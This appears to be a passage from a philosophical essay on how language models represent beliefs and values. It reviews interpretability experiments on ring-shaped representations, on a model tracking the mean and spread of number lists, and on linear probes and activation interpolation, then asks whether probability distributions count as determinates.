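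A simplex of beliefs differs from an arrangement of values. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, separated the two by steering a language model along one of eight unrelated directions as it wrote. The active direction occasionally changed to a neighbouring one on a ring that Jerpelea had chosen. A small network trained on the text learned to track the active direction, though imperfectly (R² = 0.49), and its average activations for the eight states lay on a ring in the right order.

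Jerpelea warns that mixed beliefs can produce such a ring by themselves. Just after a change, the network still gives some weight to the previous state, which is always a neighbour, so each state's average shifts towards its neighbours. When Jerpelea used only text from before the first change, the ring disappeared from the first two principal components. It remained in a different plane, which explained 38% of the variation between the states, and the true order fitted better than any other. This problem seems less serious for the weekday ring, since the token "Monday" leaves little doubt about which day it names.

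### Beliefs about a mean and a spread

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of numbers, such as "533,460,689,432", drawn from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and rounded to whole numbers from 0 to 999. Each number is a single token, so the model's next-token probabilities can be compared directly with the true distribution. The probabilities matched the distribution well after about 100 numbers.

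Little of this distribution's width comes from uncertainty about its mean. If the standard deviation is 100, then 100 numbers determine the mean to within about 10, but the next number can easily be 100 away from it. The list gives fairly specific values for the mean and the spread but leaves the next number uncertain.

The activations reflected both the mean and the standard deviation. When Sarfati and colleagues varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations followed a smooth curve. When they varied the standard deviation from 20 to 200 and kept the mean at 500, the activations followed another curve, roughly at right angles to the first. Models from two other families had similar curves. But the researchers couldn't predict the activations for other combinations by adding a shift along one curve to a shift along the other. The effect of changing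 the mean apparently depends on the standard deviation.

Sarfati and colleagues also changed the mean from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The mean of the model's predictions moved quickly to the new value, while their spread widened and took about 300 numbers to return to normal. By then, an observer who assumed that the whole list came from one distribution would still expect a mean of only about 392, so the model's predictions evidently don't rest on that assumption. The researchers interpret the temporary widening as uncertainty about what the numbers represent, so in this phase, at least, the spread may express doubt. When the list kept alternating between two distributions, the model adjusted faster each time.

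Sarfati and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations to distinguish nine means, spaced 50 apart. The probes' accuracy rose from 87% in the first layer to 99% in the last. Probes for neighbouring means had similar directions, and the researchers could approximate the probe for an intermediate mean from the others. A probe trained to tell 300 from 350 also worked on nearby pairs but was less accurate on more distant ones, so no single direction can be used to read the mean over its whole range.

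Sarfati and colleagues would not expect such a pattern in probes for cats, dogs, horses and raccoons, which have no continuous order. The pattern supports the one-variable interpretation of the mean, since nine separately labelled classes formed one ordered family. But it only describes how probes can read the mean, and later layers may read it differently.

### Halfway between two values

Sarfati and colleagues intervened on activations to test whether a point halfway between two activations represents a value halfway between two means. They started with last-layer activations for a mean of 300 and moved them in a straight line towards the average activation for 700. When the mean of the output reached 500, its spread was much too large. When they followed the curve instead, the spread stayed close to 100. Similarly, steering with the probes in a fixed direction increased the spread, while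 changing the direction gradually with the mean kept it steady, though only for means between about 300 and 500.

"500" and "300 or 700" are different contents with the same average. An even mixture of the two original distributions has a mean of 500, a standard deviation of about 224 and a peak at each of the original means. The standard deviation of the output doesn't distinguish two peaks from one broad peak, so it isn't enough to conclude that the straight path makes the model represent "300 or 700".

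Averaging activations also differs from averaging probabilities. If the outputs were exactly normal and the token scores depended linearly on the last layer, the midpoint would average the two sets of scores and give a single peak at 500 with a standard deviation of 100. The widening must therefore come from a departure from these assumptions, perhaps in the tails of the outputs. As with late steering on the weekday ring, the experiment is mainly evidence about how the model turns its last activations into probabilities.

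### Is a distribution itself a determinate?

An activation that does not represent one particular day may still represent a specific distribution over days. One could then say that requisite determination holds for a different determinable, one whose determinates are distributions over days.

The distributions over seven days fit the models of Denby and Funkhouser. They form a six-dimensional space, and the distance that Wurgaft and colleagues used to compare outputs applies to any two of them. No distribution gives Monday both a 50% and a 90% chance, so exclusion holds. Every distribution must give Monday some exact probability, so requisite determination holds too. There are also levels, since "probably Monday" covers a region that includes both a 70% and an 80% chance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Funkhouser's own earlier work on beliefs similarly treats content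 and confidence as dimensions along which a belief can be more or less specific. Balcells and colleagues' interventions give some empirical support for treating distributions as values, because the neural networks' predictions followed the distribution that the researchers put in.

A 70% chance of Monday describes a state of belief and can't be the day of a meeting. Treating such probabilities as determinates therefore adds a second determinable that satisfies requisite determination, but doesn't restore the principle for the represented day.

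Confidence may not have an exact value either. Someone who hears that a meeting is "probably on Monday" need not be exactly 70% confident rather than 75%, and a network may distinguish only a few grades of confidence. One could introduce distributions over distributions, but the same question would arise about those. The exact probabilities in a language model's output don't show that its beliefs are exact, because the model produces such probabilities for every text, and the process with three hidden states shows that very different beliefs can lead to the same output.

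A value can also be left open for reasons other than doubt. Someone who imagines a speckled hen isn't unsure how many speckles it has, and doesn't give 20 speckles one probability and 21 another. Similarly, "I work from home one day a week" may describe a rule that lets the speaker choose any day, so there is no particular day to be unsure about. These examples have a determinable but no determinate, and more evidence couldn't supply one. The gappy form of Wilson's account, applied to contents instead of things, therefore fits them better than a probability distribution does.

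The averaging code can't distinguish not knowing the day from there being no particular day. Seven equally likely days average to m, which is also the natural code for "some day" with no set of candidate days. A network that makes this distinction must do so elsewhere in the activation. One could test this by pairing sentences such as "She works from home on one fixed day a week, but I don't know which" and "She works from home one day a week, whichever she likes", then asking the model whether the day could change from week to week. If the answers differ but m and the position on the circle are the same for both sentences, swapping the rest of the activation between them should swap the answers.
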